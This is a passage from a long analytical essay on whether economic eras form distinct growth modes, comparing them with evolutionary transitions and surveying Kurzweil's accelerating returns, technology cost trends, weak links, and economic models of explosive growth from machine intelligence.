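where u is the chance of an error in each unit copied, and s is how many times faster the correct sequence reproduces than faulty ones. If s is 2 and u is 1 in 100, the limit is about 69 units. Reducing errors to 1 in 10,000 raises it to about 6,900. The improvement increases how much information can last, which is a level. Writing may similarly have let societies preserve far more knowledge while their populations still grew only as fast as new land and better crops allowed.

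### Periods based on energy

The anthropologist Robert Aunger has tried to divide "big history", which runs from the Big Bang to the present, rigorously into periods based on energy flows and how systems control them. An energy criterion suits farming and industry much better than an information criterion does. Farmers direct sunlight into plants that people can eat, and steam engines release energy stored in coal.

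Defining periods by energy source still doesn't determine how many there should be. Bentley and O'Brien describe an earlier scheme by the anthropologist Leslie White, in which culture advanced as people drew energy from their own muscles, then from domesticated animals, plants, coal and gas, and finally from nuclear power. Nuclear power was a new source of energy, but it did not raise the growth rate of the world economy, and Kuznets placed it within the industrial epoch. An energy criterion therefore needs a threshold for how much of the economy's energy a new source must supply.

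A large energy flow is also different from fast growth. A star can steadily release an enormous amount of energy for billions of years without growing. A criterion that covers both stars and factories may be useful for comparing how much energy they handle, but it can't measure how quickly an economy doubles.

Baker uses both energy and information as criteria. In his account, societies need energy to maintain themselves, and they find more of it through collective learning, so energy use shows when a society has changed and learning helps explain why. A break in energy use could therefore come long after the change in learning that caused it.

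### Whether the list has a single principle

Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether the major transitions belong in one category. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, compare the sequence to the Great Chain of Being, the old ranking of organisms from the lowest to humans. They ask whether any objective quantity, such as intelligence, energy use or fitness, increases along the sequence. If none does, the list may be little more than a record of steps that people find important because they led to humans.

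This objection also applies to growth modes, even though the growth rate rises at each step. Hanson's longest series follows the size of the largest animal brains, then the number of people, and then world product, so at each stage he measures whatever led to the modern economy. Someone who tracked the total mass of bacteria or ants would have no reason to find the same steps. The objection is weaker for farming and industry alone, because researchers can follow population through both.

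Even a real increase need not reflect a tendency to increase. In *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, the philosopher Okasha points out that the first living things were as simple as life could be, so random change alone would have made some of their descendants more complex. Growth rates have a similar lower limit. A population that keeps shrinking dies out, and foragers' long-run growth was barely above zero, so growth had much more room to speed up than to slow down. Even if steps up and down had been equally likely, two steps up in a row would happen a quarter of the time.

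In *What are the major transitions?*, Herron (2020) argues that the list of major transitions should include every event that produced a new population of evolutionary individuals, meaning things that natural selection can act on as units, and no other events. This rule removes the genetic code and language from the list and adds less famous cases, such as the Portuguese man o' war, a colony of animals so closely integrated that it functions as a single animal.

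Herron also argues that biologists should treat a transition's importance as something to explain, not as a requirement for including it on the list. If they include only transitions with huge consequences, they can't ask why some transitions have them and others don't. Szathmáry reports that multicellular life arose more than 20 times but produced spectacular forms only in plants, animals and fungi. Someone who studied only those three groups might conclude that becoming multicellular always transforms life on Earth, but fewer than 15% of the known origins led to spectacular forms.

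Defining growth modes by speed causes the same problem. Every mode on Hanson's list sped up growth at least 60-fold, but the definition excludes any change that didn't speed up growth. His forecast of another jump of that size therefore applies only if a change turns out to be a new mode. It gives no estimate of how often a promising new way of organising an economy becomes one.

To estimate that, researchers would need to include the failures. They could compare all the regions where people independently began to farm, and add episodes such as the burst of population growth and innovation that Baker describes in Song China about a thousand years ago. They would have to choose these cases by what changed in the economy, before looking at how much growth followed.

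### Would farming and industry pass the biologists' test?

Okasha also prefers to define a transition as the formation of a larger unit from formerly independent ones. He finds the idea of a change in how information passes between generations too murky, and he thinks the narrower definition is more likely to pick out a natural kind, a group whose members are objectively alike. In his view, a general theory of transitions is possible only if they are alike in this way.

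By this standard, industry comes closer than farming to being a transition. A farming family could often feed itself, but Bentley and O'Brien note that only a tiny fraction of people in rich countries know how to produce food. Most people in an industrial economy depend on strangers to survive, much as a kidney cell depends on the rest of the body.

But people still have children of their own, and economies don't produce offspring that inherit their characteristics. Countries copy one another's institutions, but they can copy one law or machine without the rest. Szathmáry accepts that human groups are too temporary to qualify as a purely biological transition. He keeps language on his list because it lets unrelated people negotiate a division of labour, and because groups can flourish or decline depending on the culture they pass on. Neither his list nor Herron's includes farming or industry.

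Szathmáry's revised list has seven transitions. He combines the origin of chromosomes with the origin of cells, removes sex, and adds plastids, the parts of plant and algal cells that carry out photosynthesis. He concedes that anyone can draw up an arbitrary list and that what matters is how its items belong together. He does not require every transition to have every feature.

He defends using two criteria by arguing that they are connected. Anything that evolves by natural selection must both multiply and inherit, so a new kind of individual often needs a new kind of inheritance. Okasha, who is not persuaded that both criteria belong in the definition, uses multicellular bodies to explain the connection. When a liver cell divides, its daughters have the same genes as every other cell in the body, so they need another form of inheritance to remain liver cells. Without it, a body could not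 maintain its division of labour.

One could defend a definition of growth modes that combines several criteria in the same way. Mokyr's loop between science and craft can't work unless knowledge spreads between scholars and craftsmen, so a new feedback loop may need a new way of spreading ideas. But this defense needs more than two cases. Farming and industry differ from the eras before them in many ways, and from these two alone we can't tell which of their shared features depend on one another and which merely occurred together.

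Farming and industry may also be different kinds of change. The biologist David Queller divides evolutionary transitions into fraternal ones, in which similar units join, as cells do in an animal, and egalitarian ones, in which different units join, as two microbes did to form the first cell with a nucleus. Okasha thinks both can belong to one natural kind with two subtypes. Growth modes could have subtypes too, since farming mostly increased the number of people, while industry also greatly increased income per person. It is harder to say what would make them one type, apart from faster growth.

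Okasha's doubts about a general theory apply here too. Some evolutionary principles probably hold for every transition, but they may be too general to explain how any particular one happened. A biologist who wants to understand the first cells needs to know how their membranes formed, a process with no close parallel in the origin of ant colonies. Likewise, the claim that larger populations produce more ideas could be true of farming and industry without explaining why people domesticated wheat in one place or built steam engines in another.

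### Transitions that did not speed anything up

The analogy is weakest on speed. Szathmáry calls the divide between cells with and without a nucleus the biggest known discontinuity in evolution. Cells with a nucleus acquired mitochondria, which gave them more energy per gene and let them evolve many more genes. But they also shifted towards slower reproduction and lower death rates, so the transition was a step backwards if judged by doubling time.

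Other transitions have had little effect on anything else. Szathmáry calls these limited transitions, and one of his examples is *Paulinella*, an amoeba whose ancestor engulfed a photosynthetic bacterium about 60 million years ago. A much earlier event of the same kind produced the plastids of plants and algae, but the one in *Paulinella* appears to have had no comparable effect. Szathmáry allows that limited transitions may still have large consequences in the distant future.

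Growth can also speed up without a reorganisation, as it does in Hansen and Prescott's model. Bentley and O'Brien distinguish the tempo of change (its rate) from its mode (its kind). In those terms, a growth mode defined by its doubling time is a tempo. Hanson and the futurist Ray Kurzweil both put biology and technology into a single accelerating series. Hanson counts natural selection as the first jump in growth, and Kurzweil's epochs run from physics to technology. The major transitions give little support to such a series, because biologists did not choose them for their speed and some of them slowed reproduction.

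The theory may be more useful for recognising a new mode early. Szathmáry thinks a population is on its way to a transition if independent units are joining together, benefiting from it, and developing a new form of inheritance. Bentley and O'Brien list more general warning signs that a system is near a tipping point, including slower recovery from disturbances and larger fluctuations. Economic historians could look for these signs in England before 1600, for example by checking whether wages took longer to recover after each bad harvest.

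Szathmáry doubts that anyone could tell in advance whether a transition will be major or limited. If the same is true of economies, evidence that people have begun to organise production in a new way could show that a new mode is possible, but forecasting its doubling time would require other evidence.

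## Successive technologies inside a single growth mode

Industrial economies have replaced their main technologies several times without leaving the industrial mode. A technological paradigm is the dominant technical approach in one field, which people improve until they exhaust it and then replace. Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) gives the example of making computers more powerful by shrinking the transistors on a chip. At an *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), Kurzweil described how engineers had earlier shrunk vacuum tubes until they could make them no smaller, and then switched to transistors, which work in a completely different way.

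### S-curves

Progress within a paradigm usually follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

X′ = r·X·(K − X)

X is performance, K is the ceiling and r is a constant. While X is far below K, growth is almost exponential. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculates when an S-curve visibly departs from an exponential. When the S-curve reaches a share p of its ceiling, the exponential it initially followed is 1/(1 − p) times as high. At 13% of the ceiling, the exponential is only 15% higher. An engineer who sees smooth exponential progress therefore can't tell from the curve whether a sevenfold gain remains or a millionfold one.

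A series of S-curves can add up to a steady trend. Suppose each paradigm makes computers 100 times as powerful before it levels off, and a new one takes over every 20 years. Performance then doubles every three years on average. If a new one takes over every 10 years, the doubling time falls to 18 months. The long-run trend gets steeper only if replacements come sooner or each brings a larger gain.

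Modis doubts that such a series can go on forever, because the small S-curves may together form a larger one. Chemists, for example, discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left to find. But the ceiling is hard to predict. Modis expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to level off at 33% of people, and most people there are now online.

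### Kurzweil's evidence from computing

Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy for 49 calculators and computers, starting with the machines used in the 1890 US census. They span five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He found that the time this speed took to double got shorter. *What Next?*, a 1999 paper, found the same pattern with different figures.

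| Period | Kurzweil | *What Next?* |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 years (1910–1950) | 7 years (1890–1960) |
| Middle | 2 years (1950–1966) | 2.3 years (1955–1985) |
| Latest | 1 year (around 2000) | 1 year (from 1985) |

The early figures differ widely: between 1910 and 1950, doubling every three years gives a gain of about 10,000-fold, while doubling every seven years gives about 50-fold. The two sources measure performance differently, but the size of the gap suggests that the early trend is very uncertain. The acceleration is better supported, since *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) cites two later studies that also found it over long periods.

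To explain the acceleration, Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to W, the knowledge of how to build computers. Better computers help people gain that knowledge, and so does N, the money and effort they spend on computing:

W′ = c·N·W

where c is a constant. If N stays constant, W grows exponentially. If N itself grows exponentially, the growth rate of W keeps rising.

This does not account for improvements becoming harder to find. If N is research effort, the 18-fold rise in chip research described earlier should have made progress 18 times as fast, but the rate stayed roughly the same.

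### Cost trends in other fields

Kurzweil thinks his law applies to all technology. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* objects that he seems to have left out technologies that don't fit it.

Farmer and Lafond examined 53 technologies and found that costs tend to fall exponentially, but at very different rates. The inflation-adjusted price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, and has fallen by about 10% a year since 1980. Coal prices have had no long-term trend in 150 years, and electricity from American nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that the cost of milk falls by about 2% a year.

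They also tested whether such trends help with forecasting. Their model is a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

μ is the field's usual yearly change, and each shock permanently shifts the path. The researchers repeatedly hid the later data, made a forecast from the earlier data, and checked it. Trends sometimes broke, but too rarely and by too little to make the forecasts useless. This supports the idea that a field can keep improving at its own pace for decades, but not that every field speeds up.

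A much broader survey, *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020), covers 1,757 fields that together include 97% of US patents. Its estimates run from 1.9% a year for mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 229% for some network software. They are indirect, inferred from how central each field's patents are among all patents. Even so, computing is a poor guide to how fast a typical technology improves.

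### Why a fast field seldom speeds up the economy

A paradigm change keeps one field on its trend, or sometimes steepens it, whereas a mode change alters the growth rate of the whole economy. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* similarly distinguishes accelerating change from a "phase transition" to new forms of organisation.

In 2001, Kurzweil predicted that the economy's underlying growth rate would keep doubling about every decade. He said US policymakers then considered growth of 3.5% a year safe. Doubling every decade from that rate would have brought growth to 14% by 2021. Actual growth was far lower. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, reports that US output per hour has grown by only 1.6% a year since 2007, down from 2.3% between 1947 and 2007.

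Kurzweil argued that official statistics miss at least one percentage point of growth a year by undercounting quality improvements. Adding a point would still leave growth far below 14%, and statisticians undercounted them in earlier decades too.

Computing is the clearest case of a field that improved much faster than the economy grew. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, finds that a modern desktop computer is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s. That is 26 or 27 doublings, or one every two years. Over the same period, US income per person kept growing at about 2% a year, as it had since 1870.

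One reason is that falling prices can shrink a fast-improving field's share of spending. Let C be the quantity of computing, O the quantity of everything else, and σ the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily people replace one with the other. Then

spending on C / spending on O is proportional to (C/O)^(1 − 1/σ)

If σ is 1, computing keeps a constant share of spending. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so a tenfold rise in computing relative to everything else cuts the ratio of spending on computing to spending on everything else to a tenth of its previous value.

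Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, find that the share of US business income paid for the use of computers rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. They take this as evidence that σ is below 1. But the fall is small for so large an increase in computing. With a σ of 0.5 and a fixed set of uses, even a tenfold increase would have cut the share from 4.3% to under 0.5%. People probably kept finding new uses for computers, which offset much of the fall in price.

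The other reason is that production needs many things at once, and the scarcest one limits the total. Jones calls these scarce inputs "weak links". A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. The blog Conversable Economist (2026) discusses a more extreme case, in which all software becomes free and unlimited. Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. If σ is 0.5, unlimited software would raise output by

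1 / (1 − 0.02) − 1

which is also about 2%, or one year's ordinary growth. The economy would gain that only once.

### Whether new technologies kept growth from slowing

Computers, engines and electricity may have had large effects even though growth stayed steady. Jones, like Baily and colleagues, considers the possibility that such inventions kept growth from slowing. If each paradigm levels off, an economy that stopped finding replacements would eventually stop improving, so holding growth at 2% for 150 years could have required a series of great technologies.

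By a rough calculation, computing could have supplied a good part of the 2%. If it made up 3% to 4% of income and grew about 35% a year, it would add 1 to 1.4 percentage points. That assumes that doubling a computer's transistors doubles the useful work it does, which is too generous, so the true figure must be lower.

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much productivity would have grown if American businesses had stopped handing new tasks to machines in 1950, while existing machines and workers kept improving as they did. They find that 87% of productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared, reducing it from 1.2% a year to less than 0.2%. They attribute most of the gain to moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly.

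The exact figure is unreliable, though the direction of the result is more believable. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate which tasks businesses had automated each year, which they call "heroic". They also assume a σ of 0.3 between tasks, so weak links limit the gains from a fixed set of automated tasks sooner.

The slowdown since 2007 may show what happens when replacement technologies arrive late. ITIF favours a theory of long waves, in which growth rises as firms adopt a broadly useful technology and falls as they exhaust it, though it acknowledges that the cause isn't entirely clear. The slowdown has lengthened the doubling time of output per hour from about 30 years to 43, which is small compared with a change of growth mode.

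Growth can be steady without a lucky match between new inventions and the exhaustion of old ones. The Roots of Progress' *Exponential growth is the baseline* points out that the whole economy is the sum of many S-curves, so one field can level off while others take off. If research effort also grows at a steady rate, the models of ideas discussed earlier give steady growth regardless of which inventions researchers make.

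A constant growth rate shows that industry has been a single mode only if modes are defined by their growth rate. Machines may have taken over a large part of the work while that rate held steady.

### Kurzweil's epochs and the memory of recent events

Kurzweil also applies his law to all of history. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* names six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology and DNA, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and a universe that "wakes up". Foraging, farming and industry all fall in the fourth, so we can't use the list to distinguish one economic mode from another.

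To show that change is accelerating, the book uses milestones that Modis had collected for his own work. Modis combined 15 timelines with 302 entries and grouped them into 28 major milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet. He acknowledges that one timeline consisted of his own guesses, that another came without dates, which he added himself, and that some entries came from an assignment a biology professor had posted online. The final list dates the invention of agriculture to about 19,200 years ago, much earlier than the usual date.

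Modis also had to decide how much change each milestone brought. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone, and assumed that all milestones were equally important. The change is then a constant divided by that time, so the calculation adds no evidence of acceleration beyond the closer spacing of recent dates.

Playing devil's advocate, he suggests that memory alone could explain this, because people know more about recent events and fewer old ones still seem important. In a simple model, notable events happen at a constant rate, but the chance that an event still appears on a list is proportional to 1/T, where T is its age. The number of listed events between ages T and 2T is then the same for every T, so the list would include as many events from 10 to 20 years ago as from 10,000 to 20,000 years ago, even though nothing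 had sped up.

Modis's list looks very much like this. Its 28 milestones are spread fairly evenly across the about 31 halvings of age between 15.5 billion years ago and 5 years before 2000. Real acceleration towards the present could produce the same pattern. Comparing lists compiled in different centuries could help tell the two explanations apart, because if memory is the cause, each list should seem to accelerate towards the date it was written.

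The list can also be checked against forecasts made from it. An exponential curve fitted to the list predicted new milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change by about 2023. A logistic curve predicted the next milestone in 2033. In a later update, Modis reports in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* that none of the early milestones appeared. Infinite change clearly did not happen, but deciding whether the 2010s contained a milestone requires the same kind of judgement that produced the list.

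Other ways of counting can reverse the trend. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* mentions the physicist Jonathan Huebner, who concluded that the rate of innovation peaked in 1873 or 1916, depending on the measure. Growth rates come from estimates of population and output, however rough, so they avoid the problem of memory that affects any attempt to identify modes by listing great inventions.

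### Field, level or rate

To classify a new technology, we can ask whether it changes one field's trend, the economy's level or the economy's growth rate.

| What changes | What to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One field's trend | Whether its costs or performance improve faster than before | Transistors replacing vacuum tubes |
| The economy's level | Whether total growth returns to its old rate once the technology has spread | Unlimited free software |
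| The economy's rate | Whether total growth stays higher after the technology has spread | The shift from farming to industry |

The last check can take decades, but the field's share of spending gives an earlier clue. If the rest of the economy grows at 3% a year, a field growing at 30% must make up about 11% of spending to raise total growth to 6%. However large the field becomes, its own growth can't raise the total above 30%. To match the 60-fold speed-ups of past modes, a field would have to grow by more than 180% a year and make up almost all spending, or make other fields grow much faster too.

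## Which criteria machine intelligence would meet in principle

A fast-growing technology is usually held back by the parts of the economy that grow more slowly. Machine intelligence might be an exception, because every industry uses mental work, and machines able to do most of it could speed up many fields at once. Most economic models of what would follow assume that the machines exist, so they can show which criteria such machines would meet but not whether anyone will build them.

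### Replacing researchers with computing power

The feedback loop has the most developed mathematics. In Jones's model of ideas, technology A improves at the rate

A′ = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated work and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. People supply L, and since families stopped growing with income, better technology no longer increases it.

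Now suppose AI systems do all the research. Let C be the computing power they run on, and let A be the efficiency of their software, meaning how much research each unit of computing power can do. The total amount of research labour is then

L = C·A

Doubling A lets the same computers do the work of twice as many researchers. Putting this into Jones's equation gives

A′ = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). This rate rises as A grows if λ is greater than β, stays constant if they are equal, and falls if λ is smaller. Ord notes that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff made the same substitution in 1985.

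Jones's figures for computer chips and for the whole American economy fall on opposite sides of this line. With λ set to 1, β is about 0.2 for chips. If software research were like that, each doubling of A would multiply the growth rate by 2^0.8, or 1.74. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take about seven months, and A would reach infinity in the equation after 2.3 years. For the whole economy, β is about 3, so each doubling would cut the growth rate to a quarter. If the first doubling took a year, the second would take four years and the third 16. Neither figure was measured on software, so the examples show only how much the growth path depends on β.

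Even a loop that slows down could support fast growth if people kept adding computers. When C grows at a steady rate n and β is greater than λ, the growth rate of A settles at

g = λn / (β − λ)

With a β of 3 and computing power growing by 30% a year, A would grow by 15% a year. This would look like a shift to a faster steady rate rather than an explosion, though it would last only as long as someone could pay for the computers.

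Ord points out that A measures efficiency here, so the equation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

### How much of the economy the loop must include

Feedback loops within one field are common. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which run better tools for designing chips. The loop it describes for AI is stronger because AI systems enlarge the research workforce itself, which then builds systems that enlarge it further. But a shortage of computing power for experiments or data for training could slow the loop. It could also stay inside one industry, like the loop between printers and readers.

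*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields. Progress in one field helps the others, and higher output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these two effects together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

A simplified version of the model shows why the wider economy matters. Suppose that a 1% improvement in A raises output enough for firms to buy k% more computing power. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

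A^(λ(1+k) − β)

If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, growth fades when k is 0, because the exponent is −0.25, but accelerates when k is 0.5, because the exponent is +0.25. A research loop that is too weak to accelerate growth on its own can therefore do so once it also raises the output that funds it.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and his colleagues find that fully automating software research, with only 5% automation in other sectors, leads to infinite growth within six years. The economists Trammell and Korinek are more cautious about automating research. In the models of full automation they review, growth rises dramatically when machines do all production, and so can build more machines. Automating research speeds this up but might not be enough by itself.

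Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, derive a threshold for the whole economy. Let d measure how strongly output responds to accumulable inputs, so that doubling all of them multiplies output by 2^d if technology stays the same. Extra output also pays for research, and in the long run each 1% of extra research effort raises technology by λ/β%. Growth accelerates if

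d + λ/β > 1

λ/β is estimated at 0.32 for the United States, so d must be above 0.68. With a d of 0.8, doubling the inputs eventually multiplies output by 2^1.12, or 2.17, which leaves more to reinvest in the next round. With a d of 0.6, output rises only 1.89-fold, and growth slows.

Today d is probably well below the threshold, because human labour is not accumulable and earns about 70% of world income by Hanson's figure, leaving about 30% for everything else. If each kind of work kept its present share of income as machines took it over, machines would have to do a little over half of all paid work for d to reach 0.68. In practice, the work that only people can do would probably gain a larger share of income, so machines would have to do more.

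Erdil and Besiroglu also give an argument that doesn't require any technological progress. If labour and capital can both grow through investment, a cheap enough artificial worker lets the economy expand simply by building more of them. They calculate that growth would exceed 30% a year if the cost of a system that does one person's work were below

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that people invest. From the hardware prices of 2023, and a guess that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost at $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20% of its output, which is an ordinary rate. If a brain performs ten times as many operations, the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware costs were halving about every 2.5 years, however, and at that pace would fall tenfold in a little over eight years. The calculation leaves out robot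 bodies and the higher chip prices that so much demand would cause.

Machine intelligence would restore the old loop in which more output led to more workers. The human population could never grow much faster than 2.5% a year, but factories could increase the number of computers faster than that.

### Hanson's model of a step change

A model can include a new loop without producing a step from one steady growth rate to another. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, set out to find how large a step would follow from deliberately conservative assumptions. Computers at first help human workers, as they do now. Once they are cheap enough, they can also replace those workers. In his simplest version, the growth rate of world product is

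(a + h·n + m·p) / (1 − q − m)

General technology grows at a rate a of 1% a year and human population at a rate n of 1.5%. Computer prices fall at a rate p of 34.7%, which halves them every two years. The weights of the inputs in production are h = 0.25 for human labour, m = 0.02 for computers, and q = 0.5 for other capital.

With these numbers, growth is 4.3% a year and the economy doubles every 16 years. When machines take over all human work, the weight of 0.25 moves from h to m. The growth rate becomes

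(0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / 0.23

or about 45% a year, and the economy doubles every 18 months.

Almost all of this step comes from assuming that computers keep getting cheaper. If their prices stopped falling at the moment of the switch, the formula would give 0.01 / 0.23, which is 4.3% again. If prices halved every four years, growth would be about 25%. Hanson's assumption that new machines are available immediately and never wear out makes growth faster, while his assumption that doubling every input less than doubles output makes it slower. If he raises the weights by 20%, the new doubling time falls below six months.

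Some people might always prefer a human waiter or nurse. If such jobs keep a weight of 0.05, the economy doubles every 27 months, which would still be an enormous change.

The switch could also happen well within the previous doubling time of 16 years. In a version with many types of job, Hanson supposes that people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job at the 75th percentile as in one at the 25th. If output per person grew by 22% a year, machines could then go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years.

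A tenfold speed-up is still much smaller than the steps in Hanson's historical series, which were all at least 60-fold. In *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the next mode to double the economy every month or faster, but his model of machine intelligence gives a doubling time of 18 months. That growth would easily pass Erdil's threshold of lasting growth above 10%, but the model doesn't explain why the next step should be as large as the earlier ones.

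Growth in Hanson's model is faster if technology improves with experience, but the results are then extremely sensitive to the weight of human labour. Lowering that weight from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady rate, and growth keeps accelerating. A strong enough feedback loop can therefore prevent the economy from settling into a new mode with a typical doubling time, unless something else, such as a minimum generation time, holds the rate steady.

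To defend the idea of such rapid growth, Hanson cited his own historical projection, which gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years. The world economy grew by 3.5% in 2025. That is evidence against the projected date, but we can infer little from it about what machine intelligence would do if it arrived.

In the new era, the number of machine workers would grow faster than output, so output per worker, counting machines as workers, would fall. Wages would fall as fast as computer prices. People could still become much richer if they owned a constant share of the machines, but an economist who counted machines as part of the population would see a return to the subsistence of the farming era.

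### Copying trained systems

Machine intelligence could also spread innovations in a new way. A company can train an AI system once and run it in many places, whereas a person who learns a skill must teach it to each student separately, and most students learn it imperfectly. Erdil and Besiroglu add that the company can copy its best system, while employers have to hire from a population with very mixed abilities.

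In the model Powell and his colleagues used, small groups forget complex skills because people copy them imperfectly, but lucky mistakes in copying also improve skills. Machines that copied skills exactly would avoid the losses, so a single working copy could preserve a skill that once needed hundreds of learners. They would also make no lucky mistakes, so they would need another source of variation, such as deliberate experiments.

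Much of what an economy knows can't be copied like this. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson 1998) gives the example of a professional who understands both computers and the field where a firm wants to use them. Computers were getting cheaper much faster than the training of such people. Similarly, free electricity generation would do little for the economy at first, because most of the price of electricity pays for delivery, and firms would need time to reorganise around the new source. Software can reach every hospital in a day, but each hospital still has to change its routines, and the software doesn't contain what the staff know about their patients and equipment.

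Copies also need hardware to run on. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that the world's computers could together run at most 100 million systems, each equivalent to a human worker. Instant copying would therefore spread knowledge much faster than the capacity to use it.

Hanson's best-known scenario relies on copying in a different way. A brain emulation, or upload, is a computer simulation of the connections between the neurons in a particular person's brain. If it were accurate enough, it could do any mental task that person could, and with a suitable robot body, it could do physical work too. Hanson thinks an economy of emulations could double in weeks or months.

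He still finds the scenario plausible, but on Overcoming Bias he called it a "substantial deviation from prior trends" because of his thesis about diffusion. Emulations would speed up growth mainly through a feedback loop, by making labour as easy to produce as machines.

One could answer that emulations would spread know-how very well. Copying an experienced surgeon would also copy skills the surgeon can't explain, and copying a whole team would preserve how its members work together. AI systems trained on data don't automatically have this advantage, since they learn only what the data contain. The two routes to machine intelligence could therefore differ on the diffusion criterion even if they produced the same growth rate.

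### A research tool or a new research process

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, distinguishes using AI to produce goods and services from using it to change how people create ideas. Only the second use could make AI a new way of producing innovations. Even then, much depends on whether AI helps researchers or replaces them.

In Jones's equation, a tool that makes every researcher more productive raises δ, which speeds up progress only temporarily. A system that replaces researchers changes the exponent on A, so its effect on growth can last.

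Partial replacement of researchers behaves more like a tool. Suppose AI systems can do 90% of research tasks in unlimited amounts, while people must do the remaining 10%. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the AI systems' work raises research effort tenfold. Researchers can also move all their time into the remaining tasks, which raises it another tenfold, for a one-time hundredfold increase. With a λ of 1 and the whole-economy β of 3, this increase eventually makes technology about 4.6 times as advanced as it would have been, after which growth returns to its old rate.

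Jones thinks people will still have to decide which hypotheses to test. If he is right, research would remain a human process, with AI as an extraordinarily good tool. A system that also chose the questions, ran the experiments and judged the results in many fields would clearly meet the criterion. If Hanson is right that most innovation comes from builders and users rather than laboratories, the system would also have to take over the small improvements that people make in workshops and on farms and building sites.

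### The case from weak links

The main economic argument against a rapid step is that weak links, the scarce inputs that limit total output, would hold back growth. Jones gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart because of a faulty O-ring. Another example is the ASML machines that chipmakers depend on.

Jones and Tonetti build this into a model in which automation produces ideas and those ideas allow more automation. If AI continues the pattern of automation in American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, income becomes infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links.

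These dates are not very stable. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes figures from an earlier version, in which output was 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable after 2100. He attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI optimists to how seriously they take weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, puts growth in Jones's fastest scenario at 13% by 2040 but expects at least 30% by then, because automation could come earlier than Jones assumes.

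The same mathematics can make growth very fast near the end. Suppose people can do only a share f of all tasks better than machines, and machines can do the rest in unlimited amounts. In the example that Erdil and Besiroglu use, with an elasticity of 0.5 and workers free to move between tasks, output is proportional to 1/f². If machines take over another 1% of the original tasks each year, output grows as follows:

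| Share of tasks left to people | Growth over the next year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 2% | 300% |

Decades of steady 2% growth would therefore be poor evidence that automation can't cause a step. But if the last 10% of tasks are much harder to automate than the first 90%, the economy could stay in the middle of the table for a long time. With 25% of tasks left and an elasticity of one-third, the total gain from automation is only eightfold. Spread over 50 years, that gain would add about four percentage points to annual growth, which would then fall back. Davidson and his colleagues agree that bottlenecks matter but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. The disagreement is mostly about how hard the last tasks are to automate, which we can't learn from a growth model.

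### Knife-edge assumptions and physical limits

In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), Samuel Hammond objects to the models themselves. In the simplest one, output is proportional to accumulated capital raised to some exponent. If the exponent is slightly below 1, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly above 1, output grows toward infinity. Hammond thinks forecasts of explosive growth follow trivially from this "knife-edge".

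The objection is strongest against using such models to describe the distant future. Over a shorter period, small departures from the knife-edge condition make little difference. If output grows at a rate proportional to Y^0.02, where Y is output, ten doublings raise the growth rate by only 15%. If the exponent is −0.02, they lower it by 13%. Either economy would look like a steady growth mode for a long time. Erdil and Besiroglu also need only a d above 0.68, which allows a wide range of values. Hammond replies that the 0.32 subtracted from 1 to get that threshold would fall towards zero as research got harder. If it fell to 0.1, d would have to be above 0.9.

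Hammond also doubts that increasing returns in one business add up to increasing returns for the whole economy. A pizzeria may become more efficient as it grows, but people get tired of pizza, and ideas for making pizza may not help anyone make hamburgers. He expects AI to bring a faster but temporary period of growth, and struggles to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting. A temporary period of faster growth would raise the level of output, possibly by a huge amount, but it would not be a new mode of growth.

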